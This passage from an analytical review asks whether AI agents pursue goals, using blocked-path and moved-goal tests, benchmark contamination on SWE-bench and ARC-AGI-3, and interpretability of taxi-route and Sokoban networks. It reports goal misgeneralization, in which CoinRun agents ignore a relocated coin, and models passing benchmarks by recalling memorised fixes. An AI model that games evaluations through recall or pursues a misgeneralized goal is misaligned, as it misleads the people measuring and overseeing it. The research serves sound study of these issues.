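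The notes helped more than the training did. Adding them to the untrained model's instructions raised its success rate to 36.9%, and the trained model with notes reached 40.8%. A separate comparison suggests that most of the notes' benefit came from the rules and the list of substitutes, since the estimated chances of recovery added only 1.7 points by themselves. This exposes a gap in the argument from detours to goals, because an agent that follows such notes gets its detour from its instructions. P2 concerns only training, so it can be true even though the agent has worked nothing out.

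### Why the gains shrank outside retail

The retail-trained model improved less on other tasks, gaining 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points on a test of *function calling*, in which a model must choose the right software functions and fill in their inputs. One explanation is that the model learned habits specific to retail, such as which shop tool can replace another. The published figures allow some comparison with other explanations.

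| Test tasks | Success without failures | Success with failures, before and after training | Gain | Share of the loss recovered | Gain when both models had notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 64.3% | 20.1% → 26.4% | 6.3 | 14% | 3.9 |
| Airline | about 60% | 30.7% → 33.4% | 2.7 | 9% | 3.1 |
| Function calling | 31.5% | 13.5% → 15.0% | 1.5 | 8% | 2.0 |

The gains differ partly because failures had lowered the model's score less outside retail, leaving less to recover. Failures lowered the score by 44 points in retail, about 30 on airline tasks and 18 in function calling. The gain in retail is more than four times the gain in function calling when measured in points, but less than twice as large when measured as a share of the points lost.

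The last column compares the trained and untrained models when both had notes written for the domain they were tested in. The retail gain falls to 3.9 points and the airline gain rises slightly to 3.1, so the two are nearly equal. This would be expected if part of the retail gain came from knowledge of the shop's tools. The notes would supply knowledge that the trained model already had for retail but lacked for airlines. The remaining gain, which carries over to airlines, would then be a more general response to failure.

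However, chance could account for much of this. The 1.5-point gain on 200 function-calling tasks is only three tasks. The transfer results all come from one trained model, with no estimate of how much they would vary between runs. The retail gain is better supported, since it held up over five rounds of testing, and a larger model, Qwen3-8B, also improved after recovery training, from 33.3% to 37.4%. But the researchers trained each model only once, so repeating the training might produce different gains. A fourth set of tasks, from telecom customer service, does not help settle the question, because the model solved only about a fifth of them even without failures. The model's general ability may also have limited the function-calling gain, since recovering a call helps little if the model then fails the task.

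The evidence therefore fits a domain-specific habit but does not establish one. Better transfer between domains would not have shown replanning either, because the same kinds of simulated error occurred in all of them. A habit of retrying after a timeout would work for an airline as well as for a shop.

The result hardest to explain with such a habit comes from retail runs in which replies contained wrong values but no error message. The trained model with notes succeeded in 39.8% of these runs, compared with 29.2% for the untrained model with notes. A stored response to error messages could not have helped here. The trained model may have learned to check important values against a second source. That could still be a routine it applies everywhere, and Chen, Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether it checked more often when a mistake would matter more.

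### Recalling the repair itself

Recovery training mostly supplies general responses such as retrying or switching, but public code can supply the finished repair for a particular fault. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks widely used to compare coding agents. Each task comes from a real fault report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and hidden tests check its changes. Because the projects are public, a model's training data may already include the human programmer's fix.

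*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) tested whether models could name the file that needed changing when given only the bug report and the project's name, with none of the code. The best result was 76% on tasks from the benchmark and 53% on tasks from popular Python projects outside it. A model that knows a library well can evidently guess the right file about half the time, so the 23-point difference is better evidence than the 76% that models remember the benchmark's projects or tasks. The difference is not conclusive, because reports from some projects may make the file easier to guess.

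A second test points the same way. The researchers removed the functions that the fix had changed and asked models to write them again from the report and the rest of the file. In SWE-bench tasks, up to 35% of the five-word sequences in a model's code matched the original exactly, compared with at most 18% in other benchmarks. ("Words" here are the short units into which a language model divides text.)

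Some models can reproduce whole fixes. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes using GPT-5 to question three other models over up to 15 turns. Given a fragment of one task description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from the changed code. Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced details of both the task description and the fix from the task's ID alone. These are selected examples, so they show that such recall happens but not how common it is.

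OpenAI also found signs that a model uses its memory while working, which recall under questioning does not prove. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the web framework involved, had added a setting of that name around version 4.1.

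This example also shows how a benchmark can favour memorized solutions over new ones. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution did not need. An agent that remembers the original fix can pass such a test, while one that works out a different valid fix fails. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, but in a later audit it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken as well.

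If recall matters that much, hiding the familiar features of a project should hurt performance. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested this by disguising the code without changing what it does. They reworded the bug report, renamed files and functions, changed the order of definitions and rewrote the code near the bug. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. A translation layer converted the agent's commands back to the original names so the software still ran.

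With all the disguises applied, the success rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming had the largest effect, and rewording the report had very little. Two of the models also took many more actions, and more than 80% of the extra actions were spent navigating the code. DeepSeek-v4-Flash roughly doubled its actions per task, from 46 to 100, and had the smallest drop in success.

The new names might simply be less helpful, since `QuerySet` gives some idea of what the code does and `LedgerSuite` does not. To check, Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. Its success rate stayed at 17.27% (19 tasks), and its number of actions rose by only 8%, compared with 76% on the older tasks. This supports the explanation from memory, though the sample is small. A drop in the same proportion as on the older tasks would have meant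 only four or five fewer solved tasks.

In one Django task, disguising the names worked much like blocking a familiar path. With the original names, the agent searched for a term from the fault report, went almost directly to the right file and finished in 37 actions. With the disguised names, it listed files, searched the code and the tests, and built a small example to reproduce the fault. It took 217 actions and ended with the same fix. The agent could still solve the task without the familiar route, and its longer search was a response to the code in front of it. It may have worked out the fix from that code, or it may eventually have recognized Django under the new names and remembered the rest.

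## How to build a block that was absent from training

An agent may still remember the fix for familiar code that has been disguised, so an experimenter defending P2 needs better evidence that training contained neither the block nor the way around it. The experimenter can either search the training record for anything similar or construct a block that training could not have contained, for example by choosing it at random after training has ended.

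### Searching the record

If developers kept the seeds of their training levels, they can regenerate every level and check whether the test layout is among them. They should also look for mirror images of the layout and for levels that match it only around the block, since a new layout can still contain an area that appeared in training. Logs of the agent's movements help too, because the agent may never have entered some of the corridors in its training levels.

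A language model's training record is mostly text. The search tool Infini-gram counts how often a word sequence of any length occurs in a very large indexed collection. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, finds passages in a model's output that appear verbatim in its training text. This works only for models whose training text is searchable.

If a search of the training text finds the detour, that is enough to reject P2. Finding no match is weaker evidence, because an exact search misses the same workaround when it is worded differently, written in another language or applied to a different package. A looser search needs a rule for how similar two texts must be to match, so the experimenter must again choose a level of description. The searchable text may also omit part of the training, such as reinforcement learning episodes that nobody stored.

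Suppose an experimenter starts out thinking it equally likely that training did or did not contain a certain workaround, and that the search would find it in 60% of the cases where it was there. If the search finds nothing, the probability that training contained the workaround is still

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.29.$$

Training can also cover a problem without containing a close match to it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) discusses two earlier ARC Prize Foundation benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The foundation kept the test puzzles private, but a developer could have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, keep the solutions that pass an automatic check, train on the reasoning and repeat this millions of times. The model would then have practised almost everything the private puzzles require,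 even though a search of the training data would not find them.

The foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt gave the grids as numbers and did not mention the benchmark or any colours. Yet in its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code. This is good evidence that the training data included ARC material, but weaker evidence that it included mass-produced puzzles, because the model could have learned the colour code from the public ones.

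### New in the world, to the sensors or to the agent

A constructed block also has to be new in some definite respect. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, distinguish three. Let $E$ be the record of all world states the agent has experienced, whether or not it remembers them. A state $w'$ is a *world novelty* if it differs enough from everything in the record:

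$$\min_{w \in E} D_w(w, w') > \delta_w$$

Here $D_w$ measures the task-relevant difference between two states, and $\delta_w$ is the largest difference at which they still count as the same. An *observation novelty* meets a similar condition, applied to what the agent senses. An *agent novelty* is an input that the agent treats as new because it cannot match it to any of its internal states.

The junction with four corridors shows why these need to be kept apart. Closing A and B together is a world novelty if $D_w$ accounts for the arrangement of barriers, but the agent observes nothing new until it bumps into B. Boult and colleagues call a world novelty *imperceptible* if it does not change the observations, and an agent cannot respond directly to such a novelty. An experimenter who closes both corridors should score what the agent does after the second collision, since everything it observed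 before that was familiar.

Many trained networks have no internal state reserved for unfamiliar inputs, so in this framework they *ignore* novelties. This does not always hurt their performance. Boult and colleagues tested agents on CartPole, a standard simulated task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agents were close to optimal for one version of the physics and were tested in others without being allowed to adapt. Changing gravity or the strength of the push over a wide range did not affect performance. A steady sideways force did, because it changed which way the agent needed to push.

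A block has to make the agent's usual actions fail, because if they still work, success does not show that the agent found an alternative. This is easy to check beforehand by replaying those actions with the block in place.

The framework lets the experimenter choose $D$ and $\delta$, and therefore the level of description. Boult and colleagues note that, in general, only someone with access to the full record could establish that a state is novel. An experimenter without that access can instead construct a block that is unlikely to be in the record, whatever else the record contains.

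### Twenty invented tools

Suppose an experimenter invents 20 tool names, such as *torvel* and *mibbin*, and 20 functions, such as fetching an order or converting a date. After developers have frozen the model's weights, a random draw decides which name goes with which function. The number of possible assignments is

$$20! = 20 \times 19 \times \cdots \times 1 \approx 2.4 \times 10^{18}.$$

Even if training had included a trillion different assignments of the same names and functions, the probability that the drawn one was among them would be $10^{12} / (2.4 \times 10^{18})$, or about 4 in 10 million. The experimenter can know this without access to the training data, because the assignment was drawn at random after training.

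However, the calculation applies to the complete assignment, and most tasks need only a few tools. Three tools can be named in only $20 \times 19 \times 18 = 6{,}840$ ways, so a million random assignments in training would include each way about 146 times. Near matches to the complete assignment are also less rare than exact ones. Of a trillion random assignments, about four would agree with the drawn one on exactly 14 of the 20 tools. An experimenter who wants the relevant part of the assignment to be new should therefore set tasks that need many tools, or invent new names for each test.

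Stored assignments would not help the agent much anyway, because it can find out which one applies only by reading the manual or trying the tools. A more serious problem is that reading the manual is itself a familiar response. "When a tool fails, read the manual and try another tool" works under every one of the $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ assignments, and an agent can learn it from either software documentation or recovery training. Drawing the assignment at random therefore rules out a stored route, but the agent could still be using this fixed response.

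To test for the fixed response, the experimenter needs a task where it leads to a different tool call than planning would. Suppose the task is to print a shipping label. The agent normally uses *mibbin*, which fetches an order together with the customer's address, and the experimenter disables it. The manual lists *torvel*, which fetches an order without the address, and *quask*, which fetches a delivery record that includes it. An agent that switches to the next tool for fetching orders will call *torvel*, find no address and have to try again, whereas an agent that considers what the label requires will call *quask* first.

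An agent that guesses between the two tools would be right half the time, so one correct choice proves little. Ten correct first choices in a row would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 attempts. The experimenter should also vary the order in which the manual lists the tools, because otherwise an agent that always takes the last one would pass.

Even with random names, an agent could pass the test through a learned habit of checking that a substitute returns everything the original did. This habit is much closer to choosing an action for its consequences than to simply trying the next tool, so the test still narrows down the explanations.

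### Longer, shorter and equal detours

In a simulator, an experimenter can put the agent in an unreachable state, one that no policy could have reached from the training start. Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *NovGrid*, provide a toolkit for making such changes in small grid worlds with doors, keys and lava. They sort the changes by what happens to the best solution:

- A *barrier* change makes it longer. For example, a door that needed one key now needs two.
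- A *shortcut* change makes it shorter. A locked door is now open, or lava that used to end the episode is harmless.
- A *delta* change, which could also be called neutral, leaves its length the same. The yellow key stops working and the blue key opens the door instead.

Barrier changes most resemble the classic blocked-path test, but they make the task harder as well as new, so either the difficulty or the novelty could cause a drop in success. A delta change makes the old way fail but keeps the shortest solution the same length. This removes the added difficulty as a cause, although the agent may still need extra steps to discover which key works.

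Shortcuts are the hardest to interpret. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, made lava safe in a maze where crossing it led to the goal sooner. The agents could discover the change only by stepping on the lava. PPO, which does not learn a model of its environment, found the shortcut, but Dreamer, which learns such a model and practises inside it, never did. This is only weak evidence against Dreamer's ability to plan, because an agent that expects lava to end the episode has a good reason to stay off it.

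These experiments also let the agents keep training after the change. In one, the experimenters switched the keys after 5 million steps and measured how long the agents took to recover. An agent that is still training can recover by trial and error, like the mice that needed ten days to settle on a new route. A blocked-path test should therefore freeze the weights or count only the first attempt.

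### Games that developers have not seen

Another way to build a new block is to keep the whole environment private. The largest current example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and aims the player has to work out. Of these games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and used to test commercial models, and 55 are fully private and used for a competition. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones and share few of their mechanics.

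*ARC-AGI-3* describes a practical test of whether two games are different enough. If a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs combined, the games probably have too much in common. This is one way to make the level of description explicit, since it compares games by the instructions that solve them.

The designers also checked that the games were possible but not too easy. Ten people tried each game, and at least two had to complete every level the first time they played. Apart from the easy opening levels, random play was supposed to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

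Scores depend on how efficiently a model plays. If a person needs $h$ actions for a level and the model needs $a$, its score is $(h/a)^2$, with a cap slightly above 1, so a model that takes ten times as many actions as a person gets 1% for the level. Scores also depend on the *harness*, the program that passes observations to the model, returns its actions to the game and controls what the model can remember.

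| Model and date (2026) | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | Semi-private | Official, minimal | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Public | Official, minimal | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Public | Keeps reasoning and summarizes history | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

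The July figures on the public games come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. An agent that cannot remember why it gave up on a route may well try it again, so a low score can result from the harness rather than an inability to plan.

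OpenAI had an obvious interest in this explanation, but the foundation's own tests also support it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and summarizes long conversations. At the same "high" reasoning setting, Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

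Astra's results are strong evidence that it had not memorized solutions to particular games. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it is unlikely to have relied much on blind trial and error. It could still have practiced on similar games, which the foundation lists as a form of overfitting it tries to guard against. The semi-private games are also not completely secure, because testing a commercial model means sending the games to its provider's servers.

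The ARC-AGI-3 games also do not close a route that the player has come to rely on, so they are not a blocked-path test. An experimenter could add one by letting a model finish a level, closing the route it used and giving it the level again. Astra would be an interesting subject because, when it could run its own code in a separate harness, it wrote a maze solver for one game and a program that checked its predictions against what happened. The experimenter could inspect those programs to see whether a detour came from a search.

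### A protocol

The following steps combine these methods into one test.

1. **State the level of description.** Write down before the test in what respect the block is new and in what respect it is familiar. The invented tools are new as an assignment of functions to names, but a failed tool with a manual at hand is familiar.
2. **Confirm that a solution exists.** The agent must also be able to find it with what it knows or can learn during the test. Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022), in *RAPid-Learn*, study cases where a solution exists but no plan made from the agent's known actions will reach it. In their example, getting rubber from a new kind of tree requires placing a tap in front of it, which the agent has never done. Even a perfect planner would fail there until it had explored.
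3. **Match the difficulty with a familiar block.** Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *NovPhy*, paired each of 40 templates for new physics puzzles with a normal one. They designed the new puzzles so that no solution could avoid the changed physics, and had people play them to show that they were solvable. The two versions should also give the agent the same instructions, observations and actions, because changing any of these creates a different environment, as *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) argues.
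4. **Add a no-goal baseline.** Estimate how often an agent that is indifferent to the goal would reach it anyway. Random moves are usually too weak a comparison, because a trained agent that wanders competently will run into many things.
5. **Move the goal.** Put it somewhere the agent's usual detour does not lead, and see whether the agent's route changes.
6. **Use each block once.** After publication, a block and its solution can end up in the training data of later models, as the fixes in SWE-bench probably did. An agent that keeps its memory between trials can also learn the block during the test. To repeat the experiment, draw a new block by the same method.

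Under the single-use rule, other researchers cannot check a result on exactly the same block. After the test, researchers can publish their method of drawing blocks, which partly solves this problem. But developers can then train on blocks of that type, and later draws would test only for stored routes.

### Scoring a result

Suppose an agent gets around 92% of familiar blocks and 55% of new ones of equal difficulty, while the no-goal baseline reaches the goal 20% of the time in both conditions. The share of above-baseline success that survives is

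$$\frac{55 - 20}{92 - 20} = \frac{35}{72} \approx 49\%.$$

Without the baseline, the figure would be 55/92, or 60%, which includes goals that the agent would have reached by accident. If the new blocks pushed any agent toward the goal, the two conditions would need separate baselines. With baselines of 35% for the new blocks and 20% for the familiar ones, the surviving share would be only 20/72, or 28%.

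These figures are also imprecise. With 100 trials for each of the three rates in the first calculation, the 95% range around 49% runs from about 34% to 64%.

The surviving share measures how much of the agent's success depended on familiar blocks, not how often it pursued the goal. An agent with a share of 49% may have had a general response that happened to suit half of the new blocks, in which case its successes should cluster in blocks of a certain type. An agent with a low share may still have a goal, since a network can fail to reroute despite having a sound internal map. Researchers have to examine the direction of the detours to determine what they were for.

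### Moving the goal

CoinRun is the standard example of a game in which an agent can collect the coin without pursuing it, because the coin is usually at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on the usual levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they usually ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. If a block had been placed on their way, they would have detoured around it to reach the end, regardless of where the coin was.

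To estimate how often an agent would collect the coin by accident, the researchers counted how often it would have touched an invisible one. This is a good no-goal baseline because the agent's movement skills stay the same. Agents that had always found the coin at the end of the level missed relocated coins slightly less often than the baseline predicted, so the coin may have influenced them slightly. Agents trained with randomly placed coins in 2% of levels went for the coin far more often.

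Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agents were heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where an agent reached it, the agent went straight through and continued right. Moving or removing one feature at a time can therefore identify an agent's goal more precisely than any number of ordinary detours.

An agent that ignores the moved goal may still have a goal. In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues compared how well two kinds of explanation predicted an agent's path: a mixture of agents that each pursue some location, and a mixture of fixed policies with no goal. The comparison gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to an agent that went to the goal's old location, and about 7% to one that had memorized a single route and got lost when its starting point changed. The calculation needs a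 list of possible goals and their prior probabilities, so it is rarely practical in larger environments.

At the junction with four corridors, an experimenter could close A and B and move the goal to the end of D. The map would show the new location. An agent that has learned to fall back on C would still enter C, while an agent that plans a route to the goal would enter D. If the agent passes with the goal in its old place but not in its new one, the detour was probably a response to the barriers. (Moving a goal is different from making it worthless, which is the idea behind outcome devaluation.)

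These early experiments each trained agents on one main task, but many current systems go through several stages of training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object of a certain shape and colour. Twelve had one training stage, and the other 96 had a second stage, usually with a different goal. The researchers then placed every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects.

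The agents' choices were mostly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose between most of these objects. Brown and Young used part of the results to score every object for each agent, and from these scores they correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. This consistency is better evidence of a stable preference than one trip to a moved goal. It does not show that the agents planned, because an agent that just approaches whatever looks most like its training goal could be equally consistent.

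Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, and the agents remained somewhat attracted to goals from the first stage even after a second stage that did not reward them. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change what an agent preferred. An agent that ignores a moved goal may therefore be heading for something that an earlier stage rewarded. To find out, the experimenter needs to know what the earlier stages rewarded and include those objects in the test.

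## What networks that reroute compute inside

According to P3, when an agent finds a detour that training did not supply, the best explanation is that it was pursuing the end. Behaviour alone is weak evidence for this, and a failure to find a detour is also weak evidence that the agent was not pursuing the end. Researchers therefore also look inside networks, which in one well-studied case led to a very different conclusion from the behavioural tests.

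### Wrong turns in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to give taxi directions in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training example listed an origin, a destination, a series of moves in any of eight compass directions and an end marker. The transformers were trained to predict the next item in the list and were never given a map.

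The researchers built three sets of training routes:

| Training routes | How the researchers made them | Rides | Weights in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | The shortest route between the two ends of a real taxi trip | 2.9 million | 89 million |
| Noisy shortest paths | Shortest routes under 50 random patterns of simulated traffic | 31 million | 1.5 billion |
| Random walks | Random turns from a random start, with the stopping point as the destination | 91 million | 1.5 billion |

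These sets differ most in their examples of what follows a wrong turn. In the shortest-path set, no ride leaves the best route, so training has no example of getting back to it. The network may have seen rides to the same destination from the intersection it reaches after a detour, but only with a different origin and different earlier moves. The noisy shortest paths add some variety, though every ride still takes a sensible route to its destination. The random walks contain many loops, reversals and wrong turns.

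On origin–destination pairs that were not in the training data, all three networks gave valid directions in 96% to 99% of rides, and 97% of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest possible. The researchers then replaced some of the moves with random legal ones, always leaving enough moves to reach the destination. The table shows the share of rides that were still valid.

| Chance of replacing each move | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
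|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest-path network did worse than the 1% row suggests. Its training rides averaged about 38 moves, and a ride of that length has a 68% chance of containing no replaced moves ($0.99^{38} \approx 0.68$). The network completed 69% of rides, so it seems to have failed almost every time a replaced move took it off its route.

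The shortest-path network was also smaller and had far less training data, which could account for some of its weakness. Those differences don't explain why the noisy-path network failed. It was as large as the random-walk network and processed more text in total, about 8.4 billion items against 4.7 billion, because it went through its training set five times. The content of the routes is therefore the more likely explanation, although the random-walk set contained three times as many different rides.

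For P2, the random-walk network's 97% is weak evidence because rides with random turns are much like the rides the network trained on. Unlike a blocked-path test, this test also closes no streets. The researchers push the taxi onto another street, and the network has no input that could signal a closure.

Vafa and colleagues had each network write directions for 6,400 pairs of intersections to see what map the directions implied. An algorithm then drew a map that fitted the directions, adding a false street only when it could not otherwise fit them. The random-walk network's map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, the researchers added random errors to correct directions at the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network's map was incoherent, rather than correct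 with occasional slips in the directions. In their view, detours exposed this incoherence.

### Reading a position and changing it

One of their own results suggested the opposite. They had trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. A probe could identify the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time for every trained network.

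As with the robot hand's memory, the network may not use the information that a probe finds. To test this, researchers need a *causal intervention*, in which they change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes as expected. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) did this with the same random-walk network in *World Modeling in Transformers*.

For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections. This gave a vector $u$ for every place on the map. They then chose pairs of intersections, $X$ and $T$, that were each one move from the same destination but needed different moves to reach it. With the taxi at $X$, they changed the activations $h$ at one layer:

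$$h' = h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

If the network uses these vectors to locate the taxi, it should now make the move that would be right at $T$. It did so in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the researchers used vectors for random intersections. Across the city, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the intersections they could test.

The researchers also tested the streets by inserting the vector for one intersection, feeding in a move, and checking which intersection's vector grew most in the activations. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of 8,934 streets. Probes fitted to some intersections also predicted where legal moves would lead from others with 89.2% accuracy. This is strong evidence that the random-walk network has a largely correct map and uses at least the map's intersections to choose moves.

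The shortest-path network shows why the intervention was needed. In one comparison, a probe identified the network's current intersection 92.3% of the time, but editing the activations along the probe's directions produced the intended move in only 20.5% of cases. The averaged vectors identified the intersection less often (53.9%), but steering with them produced the intended move more often (35.5%). So a probe can identify a position accurately without finding what determines the network's next move.

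### Following a compass

A taxi needs more than a map of legal turns to reach its destination. Beckmann and colleagues found a second mechanism, which they call a goal compass. It is a pair of directions in the activations that together encode the bearing from the taxi to its destination. When they set this bearing by hand, the taxi followed it for the next 12 moves, with a median error of 18°.

Removing the compass left at least 99.5% of moves legal but made the taxi much less likely to reach its destination:

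| Shortest distance to the destination | Reached with the compass | Reached without it |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 moves | 100% | 68% |
| 7–11 moves | 100% | 54% |
| 12–17 moves | 99% | 38% |
| 18–32 moves | 94% | 23% |

The right-hand column approximates a no-goal baseline, because the network can still drive but no longer heads for the destination. It often reaches nearby destinations anyway. On the longest rides, removing the compass eliminates most of its success, while removing a random pair of directions made no difference. Habits of making legal turns therefore cannot explain how the taxi reaches distant places.

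Random walks can teach a network to head toward a destination, even though their moves are chosen at random, because each walk's destination in the training data is the place where it stopped. Halfway through the walks that ended at a given intersection, the remaining moves must on average lead toward it. A network that predicts those moves well will therefore favour the direction of the destination.

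A taxi that steers by compass, always taking the legal move closest to the direction of its destination, can make detours without planning. Suppose the destination is three blocks north and four blocks east, at a bearing of about 53° from north. East is closer to that bearing than north is, so the taxi goes east. If someone forces it two blocks south instead, the bearing becomes about 39° and north is now closer. The taxi takes a new route to the same place without comparing routes. It needs only its position, the direction of the destination and the list of legal moves.

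A compass uses a little information about what actions lead to, since it depends on which way each move points. But it looks no further ahead, so following it is not replanning, and it would fail where the detour first leads away from the goal. At the junction with four corridors, if the dead end D pointed straight at the goal, an agent that relied on a compass would walk into it, while a planner with the map would not. In Manhattan, the direction of the destination is usually a good guide, so the city is a poor place to tell the two apart. A better test would use only pairs of intersections where every short route starts by heading away from the destination.

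The compass differs from Hull's ranked habits, whose order would stay the same if the goal moved. So a new detour by this network supports the claim that its moves depend on where the destination is, but not that the network considered where its moves would lead and chose them for that reason.

The random-walk network can also take more direct routes than it normally does, so its ordinary rides make it look much worse at finding its way than it is. Beckmann and colleagues found one direction in its activations that controls how much it wanders. Pushing the activations along that direction cut its routes from 3.7 to 1.26 times the shortest possible length, while the share of rides that ended at the destination fell from 95% to 89%.

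### Why a network with a good map still failed

The random-walk network keeps a running estimate of its position, and its remaining failures came largely from errors in that estimate. Each new estimate depends on those from earlier moves. When the researchers erased the earlier estimates on rides of about 30 moves, they could identify the current intersection only 15% of the time, down from nearly 100%.

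The network stores more than 4,500 intersection vectors in 1,600 dimensions, and most of the variation lies in just 244 of those dimensions, so the vectors overlap. This normally doesn't matter because the signal for the true position is strong enough. When that signal weakens, the vector for another intersection can become the strongest, and the network may then output a move that would be legal there but is illegal where the taxi is. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar vectors, so many of these mix-ups are harmless.

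The signal is weakest when the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination. Random walks seldom reach this situation because they don't travel far. The destination was typically 9 moves from the origin in rides like those in training, but 32 in the map-drawing test. States with at least 60 moves made and 20 still to go were 0.1% of states in training-like rides and 5.4% in that test, where they accounted for 57% of the illegal moves. This weakens the control that Vafa and colleagues used, because it spread errors at random while the network's errors were concentrated in unusual situations.

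Detours cause the same kind of trouble. In a harsher version of the test, each move had a 75% chance of being replaced by the legal move to which the network assigned the lowest probability. A single replaced move weakened the position signal no more than an ordinary move did. But the replacements nearly always led away from the destination, so the taxi was often still far away late in the ride. The network was therefore hurt by being lost for a long time, which training had almost never covered, rather than by wrong turns, which it had covered thoroughly.

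Beckmann and colleagues then added the vector for the taxi's true position after every move, which raised success in the detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%. (The comparable figure from Vafa and colleagues is 51%, with a standard error of 5 points, not the 74% for random replacements.) The improvement supports Beckmann and colleagues' explanation, but it removed only about a quarter of the failures. They also had to supply the true position from outside the network, so the result shows that the network can use a better estimate, but not that it could produce one.

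The researchers compared several networks on the same measures. An intersection counts as well decoded if it can be identified from the averaged vectors at least 90% of the time. Random guessing would give an average compass error of 90°.

| Training routes | Intersections well decoded | Compass error when steered | Success in the harsher detour test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 25.8° | 0.0% |
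| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 23.2° | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 18.1° | 63.1% |
| Random walks, smaller network with longer training | 99.7% | 17.3° | 77.5% |

The shortest-path network is the clearest counterexample to the converse of P3. It never completed a ride in this test, yet it has a working compass, and when researchers set the bearing, its moves follow it. After a wrong turn, it seems unable to tell reliably where it is, which it needs to know to work out the right bearing. So its failure to reroute does not show that its moves were unrelated to the destination.

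The interventions support Beckmann and colleagues' view of the map in the random-walk network. The original verdict holds up much better for the two networks trained on shortest paths, since neither the intersections nor the streets were easy to find inside them. A street map drawn from the random-walk network's directions would still be bad.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The taxi networks learned by predicting text, while the agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) learned from reward. It played Sokoban on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes and four targets, and had no built-in model of the game or planning program. Pushing a box into the wrong corner can make a level impossible to solve, so looking ahead helps.

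Their definition of planning requires the agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act differently because of them. Each requirement needed its own evidence.

The agent's memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square. The researchers first used probes to predict from these numbers whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which side. Other probes predicted whether it would push a box off the square, and in which direction. Both kinds did far better than probes given only the board, so the agent had computed something about its future moves that was not obvious from the board alone.

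The researchers drew these predictions as arrows, which usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over the several rounds of computation the network performs before each move, some forward from a box and others backward from a target. In some examples the agent started with a short route that could not work, such as one that would have trapped it behind a box, and then replaced that route with a longer one. In others it assigned two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. Making the agent wait for five steps at the start of a level made the decoded plans more accurate, as one would expect if it was still working on them.

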